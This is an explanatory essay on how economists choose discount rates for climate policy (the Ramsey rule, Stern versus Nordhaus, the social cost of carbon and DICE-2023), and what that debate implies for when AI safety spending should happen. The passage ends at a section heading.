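# Climate discounting, the social cost of carbon and the timing of AI safety spending

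## The two timing decisions and the terms they share

Climate policy and AI safety policy both involve a decision about when to pay for protection. Climate harm builds up slowly as carbon dioxide and other long-lived greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere. These gases continue to affect the climate for decades to centuries after their release, according to the *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A climate planner has to choose how much to cut emissions each decade. Deep cuts now cost money now, while much of the damage they prevent would have fallen on people not yet born. Slower cuts leave time for clean technology to get cheaper, but more gas accumulates in the meantime.

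A planner for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo human experts across most intellectual work, faces a different kind of harm. The planner, which may be a government, a philanthropic fund or an AI company, pays for research into making systems pursue the goals their developers intend, tests before release, and safeguards in case a system misbehaves anyway. This spending protects against a loss that may happen once and be permanent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls the danger an "absorbing" loss of human control over AI, using the mathematical term for a state that a system can enter but never leave. Such a loss, like human extinction, is an existential catastrophe. It may also come soon. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually everything,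 and lasts 18 months at full speed. That figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement.

Climate change can do lasting damage too, but climate scientists use "irreversible" in a relative sense. The IPCC counts a change as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take much longer than that time scale. An ice sheet that needs ten thousand years to regrow is gone for any policy purpose, and there would still be people around to adapt to its absence. After an absorbing loss, nobody is in a position to correct anything. (Whether warming could itself bring on a loss of that sort is a separate dispute.)

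Both planners have to decide whether to front-load, which means spending more of a programme's effort early than a level or rising schedule would. Whether a schedule counts as front-loaded depends on the unit used to measure it. Computing power, or compute, is the main input to AI research, and Gan assumes that a company's stock of it doubles every six months. A company that gives safety 10 percent of its compute today and 8 percent in six months will have cut safety's share by a fifth but raised the amount of compute safety gets by 60 percent. Gan measures front-loading relative to the compute that serves customers, so this schedule can count as front-loaded even though safety researchers have more compute every month. Measured in dollars per year, it would be a rising schedule.

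### Later harm in today's money

To weigh a cost now against a harm later, economists convert both to present value, the sum today that they treat as equivalent to a later sum. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. At 3 percent, $1,000 of flood damage a hundred years from now has a present value of $52 ($1,000 divided by 1.03 a hundred times), so a planner using that rate would pay up to $52 today to prevent the damage. At 1 percent the limit is $370, and at 5 percent it is under $8.

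Much of the argument in climate economics is about what the discount rate should be based on. *Social Cost of Carbon 101*, a primer from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, says the rate can reflect both evidence and value judgements. The IPCC likewise treats the choice as a judgement that rests on values, hidden or explicit. The usual formula, the Ramsey rule, adds two terms. The first, pure time preference, gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. The second allows for future people being richer.

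Pure time preference is easy to confuse with worry about survival. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, keeps them apart. People may want good things early because they might die first, but a model that already counts deaths separately should not count them again in the discount rate. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, the value of the future has a separate place for each:

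$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, and the factor in front of it discounts that wellbeing at the rate ρ. S_t is 1 while people exist and 0 if they have died out. E is the average over possible futures. A recession or a flood lowers consumption for some years before it recovers, whereas extinction sets S to 0 permanently. The planner chooses the discount rate to decide how to count the future, but survival is a fact about the world that safety spending might change.

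The social cost of carbon (SCC) is also a present value. It is the discounted damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, flooded property and illness. Economists estimate it with an integrated assessment model (IAM), which links the economy, emissions, the climate and damages. They run the model once as it stands and once with a little extra carbon dioxide in one year, then discount the difference in damage back to that year. Some IAMs represent energy and land use in detail and mainly show how economic development and technology affect the climate. Others, including DICE-2023, have a simpler economy but include the cost of climate damage, and economists use these to estimate the SCC.

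With an SCC for each future year, the planner can set the pace of cuts by making every cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. This is cost-benefit analysis, which puts the harm and the cost of avoiding it into the same currency. In cost-effectiveness analysis, the planner takes a limit as given and looks for the cheapest way to meet it, without putting a price on the harm. Brookings' *What is the social cost of carbon* uses the example of a goal to halve carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from which economists can work out what each tonne of reduction would cost. They call this target-consistent pricing, and Joseph Stiglitz is among its advocates.

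Some proposals to pace AI contain a similar limit, such as a cap of 1 percent a month on the existential risk that any one company may run. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what customers would give up under such a cap, without putting a monetary value on catastrophe. The cap still rests on a value judgement, because whoever picked 1 percent had to decide how much danger to accept. The planner also still needs a discount rate to compare a year of losses now with a year of losses later.

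### Chances per month and the price of small risks

Models of AI risk use the hazard rate rather than damage per tonne, which is a poor measure for a danger that may strike once. The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it did not happen in an earlier one. Over ten years, the same hazard gives a probability of about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly hazards would give an impossible 120 percent.

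This way of describing danger came from environmental economics. Gan follows a line of models dating back to 1976 in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock the planner controls, such as pollution. The AI version adds a stock of safety knowledge that scales the hazard down. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety work lowers the hazard, and nobody has measured that either.

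Cost-benefit analysis then needs a price for a lower chance of death, and it uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose that each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would prevent one death, so the VSL is $10 million. US agencies use about that figure or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that it places no dollar value on individual lives and relies on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Because the VSL is based on these small reductions, applying it to a chance that everybody dies together is a large extrapolation.

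### How much, when, and whether to slow down

People who argue about AI safety spending often conflate how much to spend in total, when to spend it, and whether to slow AI development. Three hypothetical ten-year budgets show the difference between the first two. A budget of $10 billion a year costs $100 billion in total. One of $16 billion a year for the first five years and $4 billion a year for the next five costs the same but is front-loaded. A budget of $20 billion a year puts more money into the early years than either of these, but spreads its spending evenly. Evidence that the world spends too little on AI safety this year is therefore not, on its own, evidence for front-loading, because the total may be too small.

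The economic models separate these questions by holding fixed what another model leaves open. Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to invest in total in making it less dangerous. His model treats the time before the danger as a single period, ten years long in the main case, with a one-time risk at the end. A dollar counts the same whenever it is spent in that period, so the model cannot rank spending schedules.

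Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, start from an existing fund that earns interest on the money it hasn't spent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks.) The fund can spend on research, which includes technical knowledge and trained people, or on influence over whoever is building AGI. Both can lose value over time, as when a new kind of AI makes old results irrelevant, and influence can become more expensive as competitors arrive. The model calculates how much to spend on research and on influence each year. The user supplies a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the fund's spending does not affect that date.

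Bostrom studies when to launch. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient might die first. In his basic model, the risk of a failed launch declines at an assumed rate as safety work goes on, with no budget that could speed the decline. His paper and Cook and Corlouer's both have "optimal timing" in their titles, but only theirs is about when to spend, so a reader who wants advice for a funder can easily use the wrong one.

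Deciding when to spend is hard even when the total budget and the speed of AI progress are given. Gan points out that a planner can know that a risk limit and a deadline can be met without knowing when to do the research. Later research may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated. But every month of waiting leaves the planner unprotected against that month's hazard.

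The two decisions are not always separate when the resource is compute. If an AI company takes extra safety compute from its customers, new AI abilities still arrive on their original dates. But if it takes the compute from capability research, the work of making models stronger, it increases the safety budget and also slows frontier development. Gan therefore tracks the side effects of slowing separately. Safety knowledge gets more time to accumulate before each new level of ability, and people also spend longer exposed to the models already in use.

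Climate economics rarely has to separate the pace of spending from the pace of the danger. Apart from sea walls and other adaptation, spending to cut emissions acts directly on the source of the harm, so the two are almost one choice. An AI planner, however, can double the safety budget without changing the speed of development. A climate argument for acting early might therefore support either early safety research or slower AI, depending on why acting early was better in the climate model.

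### What it would take to settle the timing

For the climate debate to settle when to spend on AI safety, its answer would have to hold across the values people reasonably defend, because an answer that depends on one view, even if correct, won't settle the question for people who reject that view. Some economists discount later wellbeing simply because it is later, which other people think is indefensible. People also disagree about who counts. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people alive at the time but does no harm to those who then never exist. On the total view, the loss also includes all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. Bostrom's paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the alternative for later work.

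People can agree on a decision without agreeing on a discount rate. Preventing the $1,000 flood described earlier was worth $370, $52 or a little under $8, depending on the rate, so a barrier that costs $5 today is worth building at all three rates. But people would have to settle their disagreement to decide on a $100 barrier, which is worth building only at 1 percent.

Gan applies a similar standard to facts. A regulator's promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Cook and Corlouer apply a looser standard, looking for schedules that do well in many possible worlds. The standard is harder to meet for values than for facts, because evidence can narrow the range of plausible safety productivity but no experiment will show whether unborn people count. Someone also has to decide which positions are reasonable. A discount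 rate of 30 percent for the survival of the species has no serious defenders and can be left out, but people will draw the boundary in different places.

An answer might also hold across the defended discount rates for the direction of spending but not for the amount. For example, everyone might agree that a larger part of the effort belongs in the early years, while the size of that part still varied severalfold with the rate. A climate result that held at every defended rate could still be no help with AI if it depended on harm that grows gradually or on the chance to correct course later.

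## How economists choose a discount rate

Economists have defended discount rates for climate policy ranging from under 2 percent to 6 percent or more. Most start from the same formula but put different numbers into it, so we can see how much of their disagreement is about facts.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose people can give up a dollar of consumption today, invest it at a yearly return of r, and have 1 + r dollars more to spend next year. For this to be a fair trade, r has to make up for pure time preference, at a yearly rate δ, and for an extra dollar doing less for people next year, when they will probably be richer. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as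 much.

In symbols, let consumption per person be c this year and let it grow at a rate g. In the usual version of the model, the wellbeing from one more dollar is c to the power −η. The trade is exactly fair when the dollar given up today is worth as much as the larger sum next year, marked down for time:

$$c^{-\eta} = \frac{1+r}{1+\delta}\,\big[(1+g)\,c\big]^{-\eta}$$

Cancelling c leaves 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, and for rates of a few percent this is very nearly

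$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. He found that when people save the right amount, the wellbeing gained from an extra dollar falls each year at a rate equal to the interest rate minus the rate at which they discount wellbeing, which is the same rule rearranged. Ramsey separated the discount rate on wellbeing (δ) from the discount rate on money (r). A planner who sets δ to zero still discounts money if people are getting richer. If people were getting poorer, ηg would be negative, and a dollar later could be worth more than a dollar now.

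δ and η involve separate ethical choices, as Partha Dasgupta (2006), another Cambridge economist, stressed. Choosing δ means deciding how to weigh the wellbeing of future generations against our own, given that they live later, while η depends on how we weigh richer people against poorer people, whenever they live.

### Stern's numbers and Nordhaus's

The British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* in October 2006. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led it, recommended deep cuts in emissions starting almost immediately. His main case used a δ of 0.1 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent a year, so r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent.

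The Yale economist who built the DICE model replied within weeks. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, worked in the other direction, from market returns back to δ. In his simplest calculation capital earns 5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent. With η at 1, that leaves 3 percent for δ, and r = 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 percent. (Nordhaus calls δ "the social discount rate", a name that most economists give to r.)

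At Stern's rate, $1,000 of flood damage a century from now has a present value of $249. At 5 percent, it is $7.60, about one thirty-third as much. The gap depends slightly on the period because δ in DICE declines slowly over time. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-run rate at 4.5 percent, which would give the damage a present value of $12.

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) guessed that most economists would accept 2 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth, which gives a discount rate of 6 percent. He then considered a policy that costs 1 percent of GDP now and prevents a loss of 5 percent of GDP in a hundred years. The benefits are 4.5 times the costs with Stern's numbers, but only about a tenth of the costs at 6 percent. Because Stern sets η at 1, growth doesn't affect his result.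 A richer world loses more dollars when it loses 5 percent of GDP, but each dollar is worth less in the same proportion, so only Stern's δ of 0.1 percent discounts the loss.

The dispute is about η as well as δ. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's δ and an η of 1, the model's carbon price for 2005 rose about ninefold. He then kept δ at 0.1 percent but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed returns, and the price fell almost to its original level. Someone who rejects pure time preference altogether can still reach a discount rate of 5 percent by setting η at 2.5 and assuming growth of 2 percent.

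### Reading the rate from markets

The best argument for using market returns is that money spent on one kind of protection can't earn a return elsewhere. At 5 percent, $100 grows to about $13,000 in a century. A planner who invests $100 and passes on the proceeds therefore does more for people living a century from now than one who spends it on preventing the $1,000 flood. Nordhaus thinks the best early investments are in equipment, education and research, including research on low-carbon energy, and that societies should cut emissions faster as they get richer.

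Weitzman adds that economists are supposed to distinguish their own preferences from other people's. People's saving is evidence about their time preference, and it doesn't fit Stern's numbers. In a simple model, a family that faces a constant interest rate should save a share of its income equal to

$$s = \frac{r-\delta}{\eta r}$$

With δ near zero and η at 1, a society should save nearly all of its income, whatever the interest rate. With Weitzman's guesses, it should save a third. In DICE, Stern's values nearly doubled the world's net saving rate and cut current consumption by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year. Ramsey had met the same problem in 1928. With δ at zero, his rule required a family with an income of £500 a year to save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

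One solution is to use a low δ only for climate policy. Nordhaus objects that this is a roundabout way of imposing a limit on warming, and that doing so directly would be more honest and cheaper. Economists would then be using cost-effectiveness analysis, and the value judgement would be in the choice of limit instead of the discount rate.

However, the argument from investment returns works only if somebody invests the $100 and keeps reinvesting it for a hundred years, for the benefit of the people who would have been flooded. If the present generation spends the money instead, those people get neither the barrier nor the $13,000. Markets also reflect the choices of people who are alive and have money. Stern's side regards them as a poor guide to decisions that span centuries, since the people most affected can't trade in them.

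Markets don't offer a single rate either. Weitzman puts the historical return, after inflation, at about 1 percent on short-term US government debt and about 7 percent on shares. The present value of the flood damage is $370 at 1 percent and $1.15 at 7 percent, a wider gap than the one between Stern and Nordhaus. Under finance theory, the planner should use the return on shares if a project pays off most when the economy does well, and the return on safe debt if its payoff is unrelated to the economy. Most climate models treat damage as a share of output, so protection is worth most when the world is rich, and the 7 percent rate applies. But much of the harm would fall on farming, coasts and wild places, which may not rise and fall with industries such as computing. If half of the benefit follows the economy, as Weitzman assumes for illustration, the rate for a loss a century away is 1.7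 percent. That is close to Stern's figure, but it is derived from market data and doesn't depend on valuing all generations equally.

With ordinary inputs, the Ramsey rule extended to uncertain growth predicts returns of 5.9 percent on safe assets and 6 percent on shares, but the observed returns are 1 and 7 percent. Thousands of articles on this puzzle had not produced an agreed answer by 2007, so a planner who wants to base the discount rate on market returns has to decide which of these figures to trust.

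### Arguing the rate from ethics

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". Pure time preference is hard to justify to the people whose interests it discounts. At Nordhaus's 3 percent, an injury a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of the same injury today, even if the victim is no richer and equally certain to exist.

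Stern accepted this argument but still set δ at 0.1 percent a year, to reflect extinction risk rather than pure time preference. If humanity died out for reasons unrelated to climate policy, nobody would be left to benefit from it. An annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to almost 10 percent over a century. Nordhaus thought Stern had justified the 0.1 percent figure only vaguely. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, add that the rate should include only background risk. If a decision changes the risk of extinction, the planner has to count that change among the decision's costs and benefits.

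Ramsey's paper opposes discounting, but in an earlier after-dinner talk to a Cambridge society he remarked that the cooling of the world was so far off that its present value was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) include the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper a rate for public decisions. If so, the two are consistent, because a person can be impatient about his own affairs and still think that a government shouldn't be. For the same reason, private saving may be the wrong evidence for a public rate.

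Some philosophers defend a positive δ. Beard and Kaczmarek compare it to parents' special concern for their children. Parents have reasons to do more for their own child than for a stranger, though they don't believe the child's wellbeing is worth more. The present generation might likewise owe more to the next one than to remote descendants. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher whose version of the argument they discuss, calls this discounting for kinship, and concedes that it depends on distance in the family tree rather than in time. The argument supports some discounting, but gives no reason to prefer a rate of 3 percent to half a percent.

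Nordhaus raises another objection, that a near-zero δ has absurd implications. Suppose scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying $7 trillion immediately, about 15 percent of a year's world consumption, to remove it. A defender of the low δ could answer that the loss is small each year but never stops, and that our intuitions about endless sums are unreliable. Either way, with a δ this low, a planner's decisions depend heavily on guesses about the twenty-third century.

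He also argues that early cuts would take money from poorer people to protect much richer ones, so anyone who dislikes inequality should want a higher η. On the Stern Review's growth forecast, average consumption rises from $7,600 a year to $94,000 in 2200, or to $81,000 in its high-damage case. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that critics who choose an η of 3 should consider what it implies today. If one person has five times the resources of another, an η of 3 makes a dollar worth 125 times as much to the poorer person. A transfer from the richer person then does good even if more than 99 percent of the money is lost on the way. Few economists who favour a high η for the future support redistribution on that scale now. Stern's position has a similar difficulty, because with his own η of 1 the transfer would still be worthwhile if nearly 80 percent of it were lost.

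### When the rate itself is uncertain

A planner may not know which side is right. Weitzman supposes that the correct rate is equally likely to be 6 percent or 1.4 percent. The planner should then average the present values rather than the rates. A $1,000 loss in a century is worth $2.48 today at 6 percent and $247 at 1.4 percent (Weitzman compounds continuously, so the figures differ slightly from those above). The average is about $125, equivalent to discounting at a single rate of about 2 percent. Discounting at the average rate, 3.7 percent, would give only $25.

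| Years until the $1,000 loss | Value at 6% | Value at 1.4% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $549 | $869 | $709 | 3.4% |
| 50 | $50 | $497 | $273 | 2.6% |
| 100 | $2.48 | $247 | $125 | 2.1% |
| 200 | under 1 cent | $61 | $30 | 1.7% |

Over ten years both rates contribute a good deal to the average. Over two hundred years the higher rate has reduced the loss to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the lower one. If p_i is the probability that the rate r_i is correct, the effective rate for a loss t years away is

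$$r(t) = -\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i t}$$

It starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest of them.

Uncertainty about economic growth also lowers the discount rate. In a version of the Ramsey rule by the economist Christian Gollier, which Drupp and colleagues set out, the planner subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ² is the variance of yearly growth. This deduction is a precaution against low growth, which would leave people poorer and make an extra dollar worth much more to them. That increase in value outweighs the decrease if growth is high. With η at 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percent, the deduction is only 0.12 percentage points, but Gollier's own average for the world is about 1 point. When each year's growth is independent of the last, the deduction is the same for every horizon. If slumps persist, or if nobody knows the true average growth rate,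 uncertainty about future incomes builds up over time, and the deduction increases with the horizon.

Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, describe a consensus that discount rates should be lower for years further in the future. The British Treasury, for example, uses 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and lower rates after that (Oxera, *A formula for success*, 2020).

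Ramsey had noticed a problem with rates that vary over time. If people apply a high rate to the next fifty years and a low one afterwards, their plan relies on their grandchildren being patient, but the grandchildren will apply the high rate to their own next fifty years and may abandon the plan. How much this matters depends on why the rate is uncertain. A planner who is unsure about a fact, such as future growth, may revise the plan on learning more without being inconsistent. But if the two rates belong to two groups with different values, later evidence won't show which group was right. The later planner will face the same disagreement and have the same reason to put off the costs.

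### What experts and the public answer

In 2001 Weitzman published the discount rates that more than 2,000 economists had given for climate policy. They ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3. Drupp and colleagues surveyed a smaller group, over 200 academics who had published on discounting, and asked about the parts of the rate as well as the total. The median recommendation for a risk-free rate was 2 percent and the mean 2.3, with answers between 0 and 10. More than three-quarters of the experts would accept 2 percent, and 92 percent would be comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. That is considerable agreement on a long-disputed question, but the present value of the flood damage is still seven times as high at 1 percent as at 3.

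The experts agreed less about δ. Zero was the most common answer, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent, so the IPCC had overstated the agreement when it reported a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. Most of the experts also recommended an overall discount rate that differed from the one the simple Ramsey rule gives when applied to their own answers. In their comments they mentioned uncertainty, duties to future generations that the formula leaves out, and the rising relative value of things that markets don't trade, such as natural landscapes. They wanted ethical considerations to count for more than market returns, but most wanted both to count.

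Nesje, Freeman and colleagues surveyed philosophers as well as economists. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares the two groups' views with published estimates of the social cost of carbon and reports that the estimates assume too much impatience (δ) by either group's standard. Studies of how people make private, short-term choices also support a lower δ. The two groups largely agree with each other and with the published estimates on η, but a meta-analysis of behavioural studies supports a higher value. A modeller who followed the behavioural evidence on both numbers would lower δ and raise η, and the two changes would partly offset each other.

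Economists may not be typical of the people they advise. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used the preferences of 79,272 people in 76 countries. Interviewers had asked these people how willing they were to give something up today for a larger benefit later, and had given them a series of choices between today and a year from now. They had also asked about willingness to take risks, which Dong and colleagues used as a guide to η. Dong and colleagues converted the answers into values of δ and η by matching the spread of the answers to the spread of the economists' values in the Drupp survey. The averages were a δ of 3.4 percent and an η of 2.2, which give a discount rate of about 7 percent at recent growth rates.

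About one person in twenty had a discount rate of zero. Dong and colleagues calculated a carbon price from each person's preferences and then averaged the prices. This average was 5.6 times the price for a person with average preferences, because a few people's values imply very high prices and nobody's price can go below zero. The table above shows the same effect across possible discount rates rather than people. The mean price was also more than four times the median, so a majority vote would produce a much lower price than averaging.

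These results are better evidence of the effect of disagreement than of the public's true discount rate. Dong and colleagues had to assume, and could not test, that people who are impatient with their own money over one year are also impatient on society's behalf over a century. The economists' answers also set the scale, so the 7 percent figure is only weak evidence that the public is less patient than the experts.

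### What evidence could settle

Stern's rate and Nordhaus's 5 percent are 3.6 percentage points apart. Their different growth forecasts account for 0.7 points of this gap, and their different values of δ account for the other 2.9. Better forecasts could therefore close at most about a fifth of the gap as it stood in 2006. Forecasts would matter more to someone who used a higher η, because with η at 2.5 each extra point of growth raises the rate by 2.5 points.

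Researchers can also study whether climate damage rises and falls with the economy. In Weitzman's market calculation, the rate is 7 percent if it does and under 2 percent if it doesn't. The background chance of extinction is also a factual question, though it is hard to estimate. But data on returns or saving can't show whether the behaviour of living people should decide what later people are owed, and better modelling of risk doesn't remove that question. When Hogan and Wagner gave DICE a measure of risk aversion separate from the trade-off over time and added a small chance of extreme warming, their results still depended on judgements about how to discount the distant future.

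η is partly a matter of evidence. Beard and Kaczmarek think that researchers can measure how much an extra dollar improves life at different incomes, and that economists should keep this apart from how much they care about equality, which is an ethical view. Drawing that line would make the argument clearer without ending it. If Stern and Nordhaus had agreed on an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent, Stern's rate would have been 2.1 percent and Nordhaus's 5, and preventing the flood would have been worth $125 to one of them and $7.60 to the other.

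## How climate models turn a discount rate into a spending path

Economists can value one flood barrier with just a discount rate, but to plan a century of emission cuts they also need forecasts of the economy and the climate, and estimates of the costs of warming and of preventing it. The DICE model, which Nordhaus first built around 1990, combines all of these. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe the 2023 version and run it at five discount rates, so we can see which parts of the schedule of cuts depend on the rate.

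### From output to warming and back

DICE treats the world as a single economy and advances in five-year steps from 2020. In each step, output Q depends on capital K, labour L and productivity A:

$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

The terms in brackets deduct the share of output lost to climate damage (Ω) and the share spent on cutting emissions (Λ). People consume part of what is left and invest the rest, which adds to the capital available in the next step.

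Without any climate policy, each $1,000 of output in 2020 would have released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide from industry. This figure declines by about 1.5 percent a year at first, whatever the planner does. Land clearing and gases such as methane add to the total. The planner chooses a control rate, the percentage of all these emissions that the world avoids. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at 5 percent under current policies, equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 a tonne.

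Oceans and land absorb some of the carbon dioxide, but they take up a smaller share as emissions accumulate. In the model, doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 3°C. Part of that warming arrives within a few years and another part has a time lag of 236 years, so some of the benefit of cutting emissions today goes to people born long after everyone who paid for the cut has died.

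Warming of T degrees above the pre-industrial level then reduces output by a share

$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$$

At 3°C the loss is 3.1 percent of output. Published damage studies account for 1.6 percentage points of this, an estimate for climate tipping points adds 1, and a judgement about everything the studies leave out adds the last 0.5. Because the equation squares the temperature, going from 2 to 3°C costs 1.7 percent of output and going from 3 to 4°C costs 2.4 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the equation to warming of between 1 and 4°C and warn against relying on it beyond that.

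Avoiding a share μ of emissions costs

$$\Lambda = \theta\,\mu^{2.6}$$

Here θ is the cost of eliminating emissions, which starts at 11 percent of output in 2020 and falls to 2.7 percent by 2100. Because of the exponent, halving emissions costs only about a sixth as much as eliminating them. In the model, clean technology gets cheaper on a fixed timetable, however early people start buying it. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that real innovation responds to prices, so the model leaves out one reason to start early.

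Finally, a computer program searches for the saving and control rates that give the highest total wellbeing over all periods. Discounting enters at this step through δ and η, which are 1 percent and 1.5 in the main case. Barrage and Nordhaus chose these values to match market returns, as Nordhaus did when he argued against Stern. Under the Ramsey rule, they give a discount rate of 4.5 percent in 2020, which declines to 3.4 percent by 2100 as growth slows. Unless a limit prevents this, the best plan is to cut emissions in each period until avoiding the last tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do.

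### Where the social cost of carbon comes from

The SCC is a result of this calculation. For each year, economists divide the wellbeing W lost through one more tonne by the wellbeing gained from one more dollar of consumption:

$$\mathrm{SCC}_t = -\,\frac{\partial W/\partial E_t}{\partial W/\partial C_t}$$

W is a discounted sum, so changing δ or η changes the SCC. The SCC also depends on other assumptions, including which climate policy the world follows. For a tonne emitted in 2020, it is $53 on the best path and $61 under current policies, in 2019 dollars. The second figure is higher because the extra tonne adds to a hotter climate.

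The table gives the results at five constant discount rates, followed by the main case and a run with damages about three times as high. The spending column, calculated from the cost equation above, compares the share of output spent on cutting emissions in 2050 with the share in the 5 percent run.

| Run | SCC, 2020 | Control rate, 2030 | Control rate, 2040 | Control rate, 2050 | Spending share, 2050 (5% run = 1) | Warming in 2100 |
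|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $33 | 19% | 24% | 30% | 1 | 3.0°C |
| 4 percent | $51 | 24% | 30% | 36% | 1.6 | 2.9°C |
| 3 percent | $87 | 24% | 39% | 47% | 3.2 | 2.6°C |
| 2 percent | $170 | 24% | 48% | 64% | 7.2 | 2.2°C |
| 1 percent | $429 | 24% | 48% | 72% | 9.7 | 1.9°C |
| Main case (4.5 falling to 3.4 percent) | $53 | 24% | 32% | 40% | 2.1 | 2.7°C |
| Main case with higher damages | $132 | 24% | 48% | 67% | 8.1 | 1.9°C |

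These figures come from the April 2023 working paper. The journal version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024), gives SCCs of $32, $49, $87, $176 and $485 for the same five rates. It also calculates the main case's discount rate differently, adding half of a 5-point risk premium to a 2 percent return on safe assets. The result is again 4.5 percent in the near term.

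Other models produce similar estimates when they use the same discount rate. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) used a separate model with its own damage estimates and a near-term rate of 2 percent. They estimated $185 a tonne, compared with $170 for DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus call the similarity surprising. People who quote figures as different as $50 and $180 may agree about the climate and the economy and disagree only about how to weigh the future.

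A planner who doubts the damage estimates has as much reason to change the plan as one who doubts the discount rate. The higher-damage run keeps the main case's discount rate but assumes that 3°C of warming costs 9 percent of output, a figure based on Howard and Sterner's review of damage studies. The control rate in 2050 is then 67 percent, compared with 40 percent in the main case, and the increase is slightly larger than in the 2 percent run. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about how Howard and Sterner chose their studies, but they also call damages the most uncertain part of their own economic analysis.

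Damage assumptions can also push the SCC down. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, get only $7 per tonne of carbon for emissions in 2010. Carbon makes up 12/44 of carbon dioxide by weight, so this is about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit used in the table, and far below even the 5 percent run. Agarwala and Tol attribute the low figure mainly to their assumption that countries lose a smaller share of income to warming as they grow richer. In DICE, a given amount of warming reduces output by the same share however rich the world becomes. Impatience doesn't explain the low figure, because their δ of 1.5 percent is the one Nordhaus used in the 2016 version of DICE.

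Tol's *Meta-emulation* estimates the effect of discounting across the whole literature, using 14,152 estimates of the SCC from 446 papers. Raising δ by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon, or $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The reduction ranges from $3 per tonne of carbon dioxide at the 5th percentile of estimates to $90 at the 95th, so the choice of δ matters most to people who worry most about severe damage.

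The regression assumes that each percentage point of δ has the same effect on the SCC, but in DICE the effect varies. Lowering δ from 5 to 4 percent adds $18, the same as Tol's median effect, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent adds $259. The median effect is therefore little help in a dispute between someone who favours 1 percent and someone who favours 2. It is more useful for estimating how published SCCs would change if their assumptions matched expert opinion. The median published estimate would be about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide higher if the papers had used the values of δ that experts gave in the Drupp survey, and about $15 higher with those from the Nesje survey.

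### One $100 project and the whole path

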